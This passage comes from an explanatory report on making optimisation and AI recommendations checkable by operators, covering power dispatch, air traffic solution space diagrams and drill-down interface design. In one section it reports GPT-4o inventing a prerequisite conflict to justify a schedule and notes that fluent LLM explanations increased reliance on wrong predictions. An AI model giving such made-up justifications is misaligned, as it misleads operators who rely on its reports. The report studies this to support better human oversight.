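With the line back at 60 MW, suppose the penalty is 25 per MW of overload. Each extra MW from A saves 30 and incurs a penalty of 25, so the optimiser raises A to its full 80 MW. Generation costs 2,600 and the penalty adds 500, for a total of 3,100, which is less than the 3,200 of the plan that respects the line. With a penalty of 35, the optimiser keeps A at 60. Whether the plan overloads the line by a third or not at all depends only on whether someone set the penalty below or above 30.

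An operator who sees only "optimal plan, total cost 3,100" cannot tell that the plan overloads a line. The overload no longer counts as a constraint violation because the model has no hard limit for that line. The interface should show the overload in MW, the penalty, and the level at which the advice would change. It should also list penalties separately from real costs, since the 500 is not money anyone will pay.

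Another approach is to let users make the judgement. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) built a tool that recommends working hours to drivers for ride and delivery apps. Drivers choose whether to set a maximum number of hours or a minimum income, then enter the figures. The tool maximises earnings in the first case and minimises hours in the second, so each driver knows which aim the schedule serves. A dispatcher should not have to decide during a shift how much an overload matters, but the organisation can decide in advance and the interface can show that decision.

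### When slack and shadow prices mislead

An optimiser returns one plan even when several are equally good. Suppose plant B also cost 20 per MWh. Any split with A between 30 and 60 MW would then cost 2,000 an hour, so one solver might return A at 60 and another A at 45. With A at 60, the line has no slack. A program that checks only slack would report the line limit as the reason for the plan, although extra line capacity would save nothing. The correct answer to "Why not A at 45?" is that it would be just as good, and the operator may have a reason to prefer it that the software does not include.

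Ties between optimal plans also complicate counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization* (2024) distinguishes a weak version, in which at least one optimal plan has the property the user wanted, from a strong version, in which they all do. Suppose the operator wants A at 50 MW or less. Cutting B's cost from 50 to 20 makes such a plan optimal, but it ties with others, so the solver may still return A at 60 MW. Only a cost below 20 guarantees a plan the operator wants, because the optimiser then runs B at its full 70 MW and A at 30 MW. It would therefore be wrong to tell the operator that the software would recommend such a plan if B cost 20.

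Shadow prices can be ambiguous even when there is only one best plan. If the line limit were 80 MW, the line and plant A's capacity would both limit A to 80 MW. Raising either limit alone would save nothing, while lowering either would cost 30 per MW. A solver may assign the full 30 to the line and nothing to the plant, or the reverse. In a standard test problem with 27 constraints, Fellahi found that three solvers reached the same optimal value, −464.7531, but assigned the same price of 2.2704 to different constraints. If the software vendor changed solvers, an operator could get a different reason for the same advice. When two limits coincide, the interface should show both.

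It is harder to identify the constraints that shaped a recommendation when decisions are limited to whole numbers or fixed options. A power plant is either on or off, and a controller can usually assign only certain altitudes. Fellahi gives an example in which software assigns five tasks to three production lines with limited capacity, and a task cannot be split between lines. The cheapest assignment costs 43. It fills the second and third lines but uses only 3 of the first line's 6 units. One more unit of capacity on the first line would still lower the cost to 41, because a task that would be cheaper there needs 4 units and only 3 are free. A search for binding constraints would miss the first line's limit because that line has spare capacity, even though the limit shaped the plan.

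The usual shortcut is to assume that tasks can be split, so that the problem has shadow prices again. In this example, that gives a shadow price of 0.5 for a unit of capacity on the first line, a quarter of the true saving of 2. When Fellahi tested software packages for the shadow price in a whole-number problem, most returned nothing or an error, but one returned 0.0, which users could read as "this limit doesn't matter". It is safer to change the limit, solve again and report the difference.

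### Learned models

A learned model poses a harder problem because it may contain no constraints. Suppose a developer trains a model on past dispatches, and it learns to set A's output to 10 MW plus half the demand. When demand is 100 MW, it recommends 60 MW, the same as the optimiser.

The most common explanation for such a model is a feature attribution, which measures how far each input moved the output from a baseline, usually the average. If average demand in the training data was 80 MW, the average recommendation was 50, and the attribution for demand is +10. Suppose the line limit was also an input but was 60 MW in every past record. Its attribution is zero because its value equals the average. An operator who sees "demand +10, line limit 0" might conclude that the line has nothing to do with the plan.

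When demand rises to 120, the model recommends 70 and overloads the line by 10 MW. The attribution is now "demand +20, line limit 0". This describes the model's arithmetic correctly but does not show the overload, because an attribution measures how much each input influenced the output, not whether the output satisfies the constraints. The size of an attribution therefore does not indicate how close the plan is to a limit or whether it is safe.

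A counterfactual gives the operator more information because it shows how the recommendation responds to a change. The operator can easily check a statement such as "At a demand of 80, the model would recommend 50" against experience. A counterfactual can also expose a missing constraint. If the operator sets the line limit to 20 MW and the recommendation stays at 60, the model does not account for that limit. But a counterfactual describes only the model, so if the model has learned the wrong boundary between safe and unsafe actions, its counterfactuals will contain the same error.

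True constraints have to come from outside the model. The designer can write the hard limits from the constraint table into a separate program that checks every recommendation before the operator sees it. At a demand of 120 MW, the program would find that A at 70 MW exceeds the line limit by 10 MW. It could block the recommendation or change it to the nearest permitted plan, A at 60 MW and B at 60 MW. In either case, it can report the limit and the margin, so the operator can drill down to a constraint that was actually checked. If the program changes the recommendation, the interface should show both versions, because operators should place less trust in a model that often needs correcting.

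A plan can pass the check without being the best one available. At a demand of 80, the model recommends A at 50 and B at 30, which is within every limit, but the optimiser would run A at 60 and B at 20, saving 300 an hour. The model holds A at 50 because of the pattern in its training data, and no constraint requires it. An interface that presented the passed checks as the reasons for the plan would therefore mislead the operator. The check also needs its own measurements where possible, so that it does not share the model's data errors, such as the lagging position report.

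### Fluent reasons and how to check them

An explanation is faithful if it identifies what determined the recommendation. For an optimiser, a program can test this by removing the constraint named in the explanation, solving again and checking whether the plan changes. If A would rise from 60 to 80 without the line limit but stay at 60 without its own capacity limit, the explanation "A stays at 60 because of the line limit" passes and one that names A's capacity fails. When two limits coincide, removing either one alone leaves the plan unchanged, so the program has to remove both.

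A language model can claim that a constraint ruled out an option when none did. Lera-Leri and colleagues gave GPT-4o the degree plan and its data and asked why the programming course was not in semester 3. It could have been, with the intermediate course in semester 4 and the compulsory one in semester 5, and the plan would have been equally good. The model nevertheless answered that the change would violate the prerequisites of later subjects. The researchers attribute this to a tendency to accept whatever a question assumes, in this case that there was a reason not to schedule the course in semester 3. Newer models may make this mistake less often, but an operator cannot tell from an answer alone whether the model has made it.

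It is safer to let a solver find the reasons and use the language model only to put them into words. *From Natural Language to Solver-Ready Power System Optimization* (2025) divides the work similarly at an earlier stage. The language model formulates the problem and a conventional solver computes the answer, because language models are unreliable at exact arithmetic and at keeping within strict limits.

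Even then, the text can leave out some of the reasons. Lera-Leri and colleagues compared giving the language model the conflicting set as a plain list of constraints with giving it a list that also included the links between constraints that share a variable. They measured how many of the reasons in the set appeared in the text.

| | Plain list | List with links |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons mentioned, degree plans | 64% | 84% |
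| Reasons mentioned, project schedules | 69% | 85% |
| Average length, degree plans | 62 words | 82 words |
| Average length, project schedules | 85 words | 107 words |

The links helped most when the set contained more than five reasons. With fewer than five, the model could give a complete account from the list alone. But even the better method left out about one reason in six, and in a control room the missing one might be the limit that has just changed. The texts were also hard to read, and by a standard formula the explanations of degree plans required about 21 years of formal education. An operator with seconds to decide would do better with a short list naming the limits in the conflicting set.

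Before the text is displayed, a program can check that every number and constraint name matches the solver's output, that every member of the conflicting set appears, and that any limit described as binding has no slack. It should also check for common misreadings. *OR-Space* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that work on industrial optimisation, builds wrong answers for its test questions from errors such as ignoring the range over which a shadow price is valid, ignoring that some decisions must be whole numbers, or reversing the direction of an effect. "A 30 MW upgrade would save 900 an hour" is an example of the first error. If the text fails a check, the interface can instead show a fixed sentence with the numbers filled in. The language model may also translate the user's question into the wrong constraint, so the interface should show the user the query that the solver received.

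These precautions matter because people may follow a well-written explanation whether or not the advice is right. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 320 people recruited online. Half judged whether a student would pass a course, and half judged whether a person earned more than a set income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right in roughly 70 per cent of cases. One group saw only the prediction. The others also read an explanation by the model in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each person made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

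The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, but people who read a neutral explanation followed the prediction significantly more often than those who saw the prediction alone. The persuasive style had a similar but weaker effect, and the extreme style added little, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. Marusich and colleagues found that much of the increase came from people following wrong predictions, so the explanations encouraged misuse.

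Reliance can rise while accuracy stays the same. If 70 per cent of predictions are correct, following 3 per cent more of the correct ones adds 2.1 correct decisions per hundred, but following 7 per cent more of the wrong ones removes the same number.

The researchers had not planned in advance to analyze correct and wrong predictions separately, so that result needs confirmation. The participants were not trained operators and had little at stake. The explanations came from the same model as the predictions, not from a solver, so the experiment does not show how people would respond to reasons that a program had checked. Lera-Leri and colleagues did use a solver, but they evaluated the text and not anyone's decisions. Until someone tests how solver-based explanations affect decisions, designers have little reason to assume that a fluent paragraph will help an operator reject wrong advice.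 Operators can at least compare the named limit, its margin and the result of their own "why not?" query with what they know.

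## Drawing constraints so that they can be read quickly

A correct explanation can still take too long to read. When Lera-Leri and colleagues turned a solver's explanations of a degree plan into text, the fuller versions averaged 82 words. Reading that many words takes about 20 seconds at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute. A controller with 30 seconds to veto a turn would have only about 10 seconds left to check whether the explanation was true.

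Checking the text is harder. Suppose the controller reads that B is 28 miles to the north-east, flying west at 400 knots, and that a 10-degree turn will keep A clear of it. To check this, the controller has to work out how the two aircraft move relative to each other. If a display colours every heading that leads to a conflict, the controller only has to see whether the proposed heading falls in a coloured part. The controller can also see at a glance which other headings are free, which a list of reasons for one turn does not show.

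Operators can read a constraint quickly only if the display draws it in the same space as the action. Zou and Borst compare two ways to show how far a drone can fly on its remaining charge. One is a battery icon, and the other is an ellipse on the map that encloses the routes the drone could take and still reach its destination. If a proposed route leaves the ellipse, the operator sees at once that it is impossible. With the icon, the operator would have to convert the charge into a distance and allow for the wind.

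Many constraints have no natural place on a map, and for these a simpler format is better. A line of text is enough to report a closed runway. A table suits a choice between a few options when exact values matter, such as the separation and delay that each of three possible turns would give. Bars suit a comparison of how close a plan comes to several limits. In the dispatch problem, the recommended plan uses 100 per cent of the line's capacity, 75 per cent of plant A's and 57 per cent of plant B's. Three bars, each the same length at full capacity, would show immediately that the line is the binding constraint, although the operator would still need the figures in MW to judge an overload.

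Three European research projects on the same air traffic problem used very different displays. As Zou and Borst describe them, TAPAS used tables of conflicts, suggested actions and expected outcomes. ARTIMATION used a heat map of the trajectories its algorithm had tried, which helps to explain the algorithm's choice. MAHALO used a diagram of the headings and speeds open to an aircraft, whether or not the algorithm had tried them. In ARTIMATION's trial, controllers preferred a version that showed only the proposed solution because they were short of time.

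### Building the solution space diagram

MAHALO's diagram is a solution space diagram, which researchers at Delft University of Technology developed following the principles of ecological interface design. It shows which headings and speeds would keep a selected aircraft clear of others. For example, suppose two aircraft are flying at 400 knots at the same altitude. With distances in nautical miles, A is at (0, 0), flying north, and B is at (20, 20), flying west. Both are 20 miles from (0, 20), where they would collide in 3 minutes.

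What matters for a collision is A's motion relative to B, which is A's velocity minus B's:

(0, 400) − (−400, 0) = (400, 400).

A therefore moves north-east relative to B, straight along the line between them. If the relative velocity pointed at an angle α to that line, A would pass B at a closest distance of *d* · sin α, where *d* is the present distance. The required separation is 5 miles, so there is a conflict whenever α is smaller than arcsin(5/*d*). Here *d* is √(20² + 20²) = 28.3 miles, so the limit is 10.2 degrees. On a map, the limits on either side are the two lines from A that just touch a circle of radius 5 miles around B. A relative velocity that points between these lines takes A into the circle.

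A controller can instruct A's heading and speed, but not its velocity relative to B. The diagram therefore plots A's possible velocities, with direction showing heading and distance from the centre showing speed. Adding B's velocity back moves the tip of the wedge from the centre to a point 400 knots to the west. From there the wedge opens towards the north-east, 10.2 degrees to either side of the line of sight. The velocities A can fly form a ring around the centre, between A's lowest and highest speeds. The part of the ring inside the wedge is a roughly triangular no-go zone.

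At 400 knots, the zone runs from 20.4 degrees left of north to 20.4 degrees right, so A must turn at least 20.4 degrees either way. These limits are twice 10.2 degrees because, when both aircraft fly at the same speed, turning A turns the relative velocity by only half as much.

Suppose the software recommends a turn of 10 degrees to the right. The diagram shows it as a line from the centre that ends well inside the zone, about halfway from the middle to the edge, so the controller can reject the turn without calculating anything. The turn would rotate the relative velocity by 5 degrees, giving a closest distance of 28.3 × sin 5°, or 2.5 miles. Even a 20-degree turn would fall just short, at 4.9 miles. The diagram does not make it obvious to a beginner that turning right would take A behind B and turning left would take it in front.

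The zone widens as the aircraft approach each other.

| Time before A turns | Distance to B (NM) | Half-angle | Smallest safe turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.3 | 10.2° | 20.4° |
| 30 seconds | 23.6 | 12.2° | 24.5° |
| 1 minute | 18.9 | 15.4° | 30.8° |
| 2 minutes | 9.4 | 32.0° | 64.1° |

Software that plans for 6 miles of separation would initially recommend a 24.5-degree turn. If it waited out a 30-second veto window before sending the instruction, the same turn would yield exactly 5 miles, leaving no reserve. The display should redraw the zone continuously so that the controller sees its edge moving towards the recommended heading. It should also show the extra mile as a paler band along the edge, because a heading in that band meets the separation rule but not the software's preferred 6 miles.

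These figures assume that both aircraft fly straight at constant speed and that A turns instantly. If B is about to turn, the zone is in the wrong place, even if its sharp edges make it look exact.

### Clutter, overlap and missing dimensions

With more aircraft, the software draws a zone for each, and everything outside the zones is free. Overlapping zones are hard to tell apart if they are drawn in a single colour. Suppose a third aircraft, C, blocks headings from 15 to 50 degrees right. The zones for B and C then merge into one band from 20.4 degrees left to 50 degrees right. The controller can see that a right turn of 25 degrees is unsafe, but not that C alone rules it out. If C is about to leave the sector, that turn will soon be available. Outlining each zone separately keeps them distinct but adds lines to an already crowded display. The controller also needs a way to get from a zone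 to the aircraft that causes it.

Controllers who tried an early version asked for a simpler picture. Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, a doctoral thesis from Delft, describes the changes that followed. The researchers moved the diagram from a separate window onto the radar picture, around the selected aircraft, and highlighted the other aircraft in conflict with it. They left out conflicts more than eight minutes away, coloured those less than two minutes away red, and coloured those two to five minutes away yellow. They reduced the full ring to a "heading band", which shows the zones only for the aircraft's current speed.

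The last change removes the speed dimension, which makes combined changes of speed and heading harder to see. In the worked example, A would have to slow to 278 knots or accelerate to 575 to stay clear of B by changing speed alone, and airliners at cruising altitude have little room to change speed. But if A could slow to 360 knots, it would need a right turn of only 15.8 degrees instead of 20.4. (A left turn would have to grow to 31 degrees, since A would be crossing in front of B more slowly.) The full diagram shows such combinations at once. With the heading band, the controller has to scroll through the speeds and remember how the zones moved.

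Neither version has an axis for altitude. If B is 1,000 feet above A, the two are separated whatever their headings, and a zone for B would rule out safe turns. The software can omit B's zone, but it must restore it as soon as B begins to descend. The diagram also cannot show that A might climb, which could be the easiest solution. One remedy is to place a strip of flight levels beside the ring and colour the occupied ones in the same way.

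A diagram that is easy to read can also change how people work. After the experiment described in Westin's thesis, several controllers said that the heading band tended to drive their actions. In busy traffic they became reactive and cut short their own assessment of conflicts. A controller who moves each aircraft's line out of the red will keep the aircraft apart but may lose track of the wider plan for the sector, which they would need if the data behind the red zones were wrong.

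### Advice that matches the controller

That experiment was part of MUFASA, a European project to test whether controllers would accept software that solves conflicts the way they do. Sixteen professional controllers from Shannon in Ireland first resolved conflicts by hand, using the heading band. Three weeks later they worked through the same traffic, rotated and relabelled so that they would not recognise it. This time they received recommendations that appeared to come from automation, and had 15 seconds to accept or reject each one. Half were actually replays of the controller's own earlier solutions, and the rest were a colleague's different but workable solutions.

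Controllers accepted 75.0 per cent of the 256 recommendations that replayed their own solutions and 56.6 per cent of those that replayed their colleagues', a significant difference. They also answered faster when the solution was their own, taking 4.9 seconds on average compared with 5.9.

One likely reason is that controllers are inconsistent. Westin later compared controllers' manual solutions to a repeated conflict and found them consistent in broad choices, such as whether to move one aircraft or both, but inconsistent in details, such as whether to turn left or right and by how many degrees. A replay could therefore fit a controller's general style and still look wrong to that controller when it was shown.

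Distrust of automation is another possibility. Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested this in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (2015) by telling five experienced controllers that some recommendations came from a colleague and others from software. The controllers accepted 19 out of 20, which left too few rejections to compare. In a questionnaire, some admitted accepting advice they disagreed with.

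MUFASA also varied what happened if a controller did nothing. In one condition the recommendation lapsed after 15 seconds, and in the other the software carried it out. This made no detectable difference, but controllers nearly always answered long before the time ran out, so what they experienced rarely differed between the two conditions. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about management by exception, in which a busy controller may not answer at all.

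Acceptance depended almost as much on how busy the traffic was as on whose solution was recommended. Controllers accepted 74.6 per cent of recommendations in busy scenarios and 57.0 per cent in quiet ones. Westin suggests that under time pressure they did not evaluate the advice fully. This did no harm in the experiment because every recommendation was workable. The researchers had told the controllers that the recommendations would always solve the conflict, so a rejection meant that the controller preferred another solution. The rejection rate therefore does not measure their ability to spot an unsafe recommendation.

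The setting was also simpler than real work. The simulation ran at four times normal speed with all traffic at one altitude, and the controllers averaged only two and a half years' experience. The manual session always came first, so practice may have changed some controllers' preferences before they saw their own solutions again.

### Showing more of the constraints

Controllers may reject workable advice because they cannot see the reasons for it, so the 2015 paper tested whether a fuller display would raise acceptance. Nine trainee controllers received recommendations with the heading band in one run and the full triangular zones in another. They accepted 26 of 36 recommendations, with no difference between the displays. In questionnaires, they found the triangles more cluttered but better for understanding why the software had suggested a solution, and they preferred them overall.

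Westin and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between what the trainees said and what they accepted. The heading band already shows the constraints, so the triangles may have added too little to change decisions. Both displays also show only which actions are possible, not why the software chose one safe turn over another. With nine people and 36 decisions, though, the experiment could have missed anything but a large effect.

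*Effect of ATC Automation Transparency on Acceptance of Resolution Advisories* (2019) reports a later Delft experiment with 16 participants in two groups. One group's display stated the variables that the automation used in its reasoning, while the other group could infer them from the picture on its display. Both groups could preview the automation's solution beside their own.

The groups did not differ significantly in acceptance, workload or frustration. The group with explicit variables received more short-term collision alerts. The extra reading might have drawn attention away from the traffic, but this group's automation was also active for longer, and the experiment cannot separate such causes. Neither group made full use of the preview. With so few participants, each of whom saw only one display, the lack of significant differences does not show that the displays are equally good,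 but it does give designers a reason not to assume that printing every variable will help.

MAHALO combined both questions in a larger study. Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (2022), tested 32 experienced controllers, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. The controllers first resolved 36 conflicts by hand. Some weeks later they supervised an automated agent that handled routine traffic and recommended headings when two aircraft were in conflict. Each controller saw three kinds of advice, one based on their own solutions, one on the group's, and one from a program that simply minimised detours. Each kind appeared with three displays: a line for the proposed heading, the line with the solution space diagram, and both with text giving the software's target separation.

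The display had no significant main effect on any measure, though responses tended to be less favourable with more information. The effects of matching the advice to the controller varied with the site and the scenario. In one Italian scenario, controllers agreed most with the optimising program's advice and altered its separation by an average of 0.54 miles, compared with 1.62 miles for advice based on their own solutions. In one Swedish scenario, controllers agreed least with the program's advice and altered its separation most.

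The separation each program aimed for helps to explain the reversal. The optimising program aimed for 6.6 and 7.7 miles in the two Italian scenarios, but for more than 10 miles in both Swedish ones. Controllers who usually kept a separation close to the target generally responded better. More information could widen the gap between them and the others, who could see that the target differed from their own once the text stated it. In one Italian scenario with the fullest display, the controllers closer to the target typically left the separation as it was, while the others changed it by a median of 2.57 miles.

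This last finding comes from many comparisons between groups of seven or nine people, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The personal advice was also less personal than intended, because the researchers had too little data to train a model for each controller and instead derived the advice from patterns in six solutions per conflict. The Italian controllers could modify a recommendation but had no button to reject it. Even so, the reasoning is persuasive. If a display makes the software's aim clear, people who share that aim will agree more and people who don't will agree less, so average agreement may not change. Westin and colleagues conclude that a display should be designed to help people understand the software, whether or not they agree with it.

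### Accepting advice and judging it well

Acceptance can stay the same even when judgement improves greatly. Suppose software proposes ten turns, of which eight are safe and two, like the 10-degree turn in the example, are not. With one display, a controller accepts six of the safe turns and both unsafe ones. With a better display, the controller accepts only the eight safe turns. Acceptance is 80 per cent in both cases. Only an experiment that includes wrong advice can reveal the difference between the displays. MUFASA and MAHALO did not include deliberately unsafe advice, so neither can show whether the solution space diagram helps controllers catch it.

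A recent study of drone traffic comes closer, because it measured what happened to the aircraft. Zou (2025), in *Transparent Path Planning For Uncrewed Air Traffic Management*, asked 16 staff and students at Delft to supervise software that routed delivery drones around Rotterdam The Hague Airport. The participants had to keep the drones at least 1 kilometre from crewed aircraft with as little delay as possible. If the software's route was unsatisfactory, they could close off part of the airspace or steer a drone themselves. Each participant completed eight five-minute runs. In four of them, the software failed to find a route for one drone.

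The map started almost empty, and eight buttons added layers of information, including the wind, the ellipse of possible routes, and the routes the algorithm had explored. The most useful layer put an orange cross on a drone's route at the point where the drone would come closest to a crewed aircraft. The cross turned red if the distance would be less than 1 kilometre. A cross shows far less than a solution space diagram because it covers only the route already chosen. But with up to 16 drones on the screen, people first have to find the one at risk, and a red cross is enough for that.

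When routing failed, participants typically looked for more information, including what had changed and how the algorithm had searched. Zou compared an algorithm that works through the cells of a grid with one that grows a branching tree from random points. The tree seemed to give better hints for steering a drone by hand, and participants generally reported a lower workload with it. In one failure, every branch to the left had failed to cross an aircraft's path against a headwind, which suggested going right. These hints can mislead, because the algorithm stopped after a fixed number of samples, so an area without branches may be blocked or just unexplored.

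In the simpler scenario, 15 of the 16 participants resolved the failure with each algorithm. In the more complex one, where the drone conflicted with two crewed aircraft, 11 succeeded with the grid and 12 with the tree. When the software had not failed, stepping in did not consistently reduce delays, partly because some participants chose wider margins.

Every participant had all eight layers available, so the study cannot show how they would have done without them. None was working as a professional controller in the experiment, and the task left out altitude, so participants could not resolve a conflict by sending a drone lower. The interface also announced each routing failure on screen, so participants had to recover from a failure they already knew about, which is easier than noticing that a confident recommendation is wrong.

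## Linking the recommendation to its constraints and data

A controller may have to trace a confident recommendation back to its data to notice that it is wrong. For the recommended turn, this means going from the turn to the 6-mile limit, then to B, and then to B's position report. Opening the limit should highlight B on the radar picture, and opening B should show the position the software used, with its source and age, so that the controller can compare it with the radar.

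The links should also lead from the data back up to the recommendations, so that a controller who hears that B's transmitter is faulty can find every recommendation that depends on it without opening each one.

### Following a position error to its source

In the example used to build the solution space diagram, A is at (0, 0) flying north and B is at (20, 20) flying west. Both fly at 400 knots and will collide in 3 minutes. Suppose B's ADS-B reports lag 7.5 miles behind it, so the software places B at (27.5, 20) while the radar symbol stays at (20, 20).

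Seen from A, the reported position is √(27.5² + 20²) = 34.0 miles away on a bearing of 54 degrees, measured clockwise from north. The lag does not affect B's reported speed or direction, so A still moves north-east relative to B, on a bearing of 45 degrees. The 9-degree difference gives a predicted closest distance of

34.0 × sin 9° ≈ 5.3 nautical miles.

The required separation is 5 miles, so the collision course now appears just clear.

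| | B's true position | B's reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Bearing from A | 45° | 54° |
| Distance from A | 28.3 NM | 34.0 NM |
| Closest distance if neither aircraft turns | 0 NM | 5.3 NM |
| Headings in conflict at 400 knots | 20.4° left to 20.4° right | 1.0° right to 34.9° right |
| Smallest turn that gives 6 NM | 24.5° either way | 2.4° left |

Because the software plans for 6 miles, it would recommend turning A left by 2.4 degrees. The diagram uses the same report, so it would show that heading as free. In reality the aircraft would pass about 0.6 miles apart.

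The controller can detect the error by using the link from the conflict zone to the aircraft. The centre line of the zone runs parallel to the line from A to the reported position used in the calculation, so it points along 54 degrees. When the controller clicks the zone, B's radar symbol lights up at 45 degrees. The two directions should match. The mismatch would be easier to see if the click also drew the line from A to the reported position, because that line would end in empty airspace 7.5 miles behind B.

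The angle shrinks with distance, so beyond about 50 miles a lag of this size is too small to notice in the diagram. A written comparison, such as "radar and ADS-B differ by 7.5 NM", works at any range. The software can calculate that difference, so it should flag a large one without requiring a click. It may not be able to determine which source is wrong, so the controller has to decide.

### Five questions and their replies

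An operator can answer only one kind of question by following the path to the data. They may also want to know why the software chose this action, why it didn't choose another, what would happen in other circumstances, and what has changed since they last looked. The table lists a control and a reply for each question, assuming the position reports are accurate and the software recommends turning A 24.5 degrees to the right.

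| Question | Control | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Why this turn? | Click the proposed heading | "A smaller right turn passes within 6 NM of B." B and its zone light up. |
| Why not 10° right? | Drag the heading line to 10° | "Closest distance to B 2.5 NM." |
| What if I wait 30 seconds? | Move a time slider | "The same turn then gives 5.0 NM." |
| What has changed? | Click a "changed" mark beside the advice | "Right turn now 29.5°, was 24.5°. B is 4.7 NM closer." |
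| Where does this value come from? | Click the value | "B's position: ADS-B, 4 s old. Radar agrees within 0.2 NM." |

The software can use the geometry to answer "why not?" immediately for a single turn, but for a larger plan it has to solve the problem again. To answer "what has changed?", it has to keep the previous recommendation and its inputs, which a designer must plan for from the start. Without that record, a controller who looks away for half a minute could return to a different recommended turn and not know that it had changed.

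When a user asks about a value, the system should show whether an independent source agrees with it. If there is no such source, the system should show that too, because the user could mistake a blank for agreement.

In *Requirements for Data Mining the Decision Space*, Drury, Klein and colleagues worked out which links a display would need when the outcome of a choice is uncertain. Their example is an emergency dispatcher deciding how many fire engines to send. A simulation runs each choice many times with different fire sizes and traffic, and the display plots the cost of every run. The dispatcher can select the worst outcomes to see the conditions that produced them, or select a condition to see the outcomes that followed. In the simulated data, sending two engines or fewer always led to a bad result. Sending more than three from Station B always led to a good result if the fire was small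 and they arrived in less than seven minutes, so the dispatcher would need to check the traffic before choosing that station.

Tracing a bad outcome to its cause is useful because the cause may be preventable, and the dispatcher can then amend the plan instead of dropping it. Drury and colleagues also require the display to show the conditions behind two outcomes at the same time on request, so the user does not have to remember one while looking at the other. They illustrated their requirements with mock-ups and had not yet tested them with users.

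### Few steps, and a quick way back

Every link takes the operator's attention away from the rest of the work. *Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (Hill, Kovesdi and colleagues, 2025) sets rules for this problem at Fermilab, a US particle physics laboratory whose operators run several accelerators from one control room. The rules are based on staff interviews, human-factors principles and practice at other accelerators rather than on experiments, and the guide leaves many details to later testing with operators.

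The guide encourages designers to combine raw readings into summaries, such as "open" or "closed" for a whole set of safety conditions, but users must be able to get from every summary to the data behind it. In the air traffic example, "6.0 NM" is also a summary, because it combines two positions, two velocities and a prediction. If the controller can't view those data, they can't see the faulty position.

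Routine tasks should ideally take no more than three interactions, and moving one level should take only one. The path from the turn to B's position report takes three, so it just meets this target. If each step takes three seconds including reading, the controller uses nine of the 30 seconds available. A shortcut from the turn straight to its oldest position report would save two steps.

Another way to save steps is to show the reasons beside the recommendation. Montano, McDermid and Cairns tested this with 13 airline pilots in a flight simulator in *Effective Naturalistic Decision Support for Dynamic Reconfiguration Onboard Modern Aircraft*. After a fault, software offered two ways to reconfigure the aircraft's computers, one of them wrong, and pilots could click back and forth between them before deciding. In their first two flights, pilots saw only a description of the fault. In the next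 two they also saw a diagram of it, and in the last two they also saw the reasons for each option and the consequences of choosing it.

Correct decisions rose from 15 out of 26 to 20 and then 22. The average decision time fell from 37 seconds to 35 and then 29, and the average number of clicks fell from 3.8 to 2.9 and then 2.3. Pilots apparently had less need to switch between the options once they could read what each would do. But everyone saw the displays in the same order, so practice may account for part of the improvement.

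Details should not cover the main picture. Hill and colleagues ask designers to preserve the context, such as the time and the state of the machine, when a user moves between views. For a controller, that means B's data should open in a panel beside the radar picture, with both aircraft still highlighted and the veto countdown still visible. A full-screen window would hide the rest of the traffic when the controller has already stopped scanning it.

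Backing out should take no more steps than drilling down. The Fermilab guide requires a permanent top-level menu and a trail showing where the user is, because people become frustrated when they cannot back out of a page. For the turn, the trail might read "Turn A › 6 NM limit › B › Position report", with each part clickable. A single key should close all the detail views and restore the display as it was before the user opened them.

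Alarms need to stay visible at every level of the drill-down, because a controller may be three levels into one recommendation when another pair of aircraft comes into conflict. Under the guide, critical conditions must appear on every relevant page, and safety-related messages must remain until someone acknowledges them. An alarm should also identify the data that triggered it, so that the operator can check it as they would a recommendation.

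Old data need a visible mark, since a frozen display looks much like a steady process. The guide calls for a "heartbeat", a sign that data are still arriving, and reserves the colour magenta for bad data. Specific information, such as "ADS-B, 12 s old, no radar", is more useful than a general grade because it gives a pilot something to check. In a second experiment, Montano and colleagues gave pilots wrong advice labelled either "low" or "medium" reliability, and those who saw "medium" took significantly longer to decide. The groups were small, but the result makes sense, because a pilot cannot check anything from the word "medium" alone.

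Operators also need to see what they can open. Some of Fermilab's existing displays contain invisible buttons that operators have to know are there. The guide bans these and requires controls that act on equipment to look different from those used for navigation. In a drill-down interface, the second rule prevents a controller from making the serious mistake of clicking a turn to inspect it and accepting it instead.

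### Clicking, hovering, trying and asking

Hovering is the quickest way to see a detail and suits brief questions, such as which conflict zone belongs to an aircraft. However, the detail disappears when the cursor moves away, and in crowded traffic the cursor may trigger unwanted details. Clicking takes slightly more effort but keeps the detail open while the controller looks elsewhere, so it is better for comparing B's reported position with the radar.

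A trial plan is a draft action that the controller can adjust on the display before deciding whether to carry it out. The controller can use it to explore "why not?" and "what if?" questions in the same form as the instruction they will issue. The draft must look different from the real route, and sending it must take a separate action. Otherwise, a controller might believe that an aircraft has received an instruction that is still only on the screen.

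Typing questions is slow. "Why not turn A right 10 degrees?" has 32 characters and takes about 10 seconds to type at 40 words a minute, whereas dragging a line to 10 degrees takes a second or two. Speaking is faster and leaves the hands free, but controllers already spend much of their time talking to pilots, and speech recognition may get a number wrong. Typed or spoken questions are most useful when there is no object on the screen to click, as with "Which recommendations in the last hour used B's reports?" Such questions usually come up after the urgent decision, when there is time to type.

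### NASA's on-request resolver

Software can also draw up the trial plan itself when the controller asks for one. Homola, Morey and colleagues studied such a tool in a 2012 NASA simulation, described in *Analysis of Interactive Conflict Resolution Tool Usage in a Mixed Equipage Environment*. Five controllers each ran a sector through six 40-minute sessions, with about 50 per cent more traffic than normal at the time. Half of the aircraft could receive instructions by data link, and the others needed them by voice. The software displayed each predicted conflict and the time left before it, but proposed a solution only on request.

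The controller's choice of where to click also set a preference for the solution.

| Item clicked | Solution the software tried to find |
|---|---|
| Altitude in an aircraft's label | A new altitude for that aircraft |
| Route symbol in the label | A new route for that aircraft |
| Time to conflict in the label | Any change for that aircraft |
| Row in the list of conflicts | Any change for either aircraft |

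This let the controller ask a fairly precise question with a single click. The software departed from the preference if it could not otherwise find a conflict-free solution. The solution appeared as a trial plan, which the controller could modify, cancel or send. A separate menu listed a range of altitudes and marked each as clear or with the time until a conflict, so the controller could see the answer to "why not climb?" for several altitudes at once.

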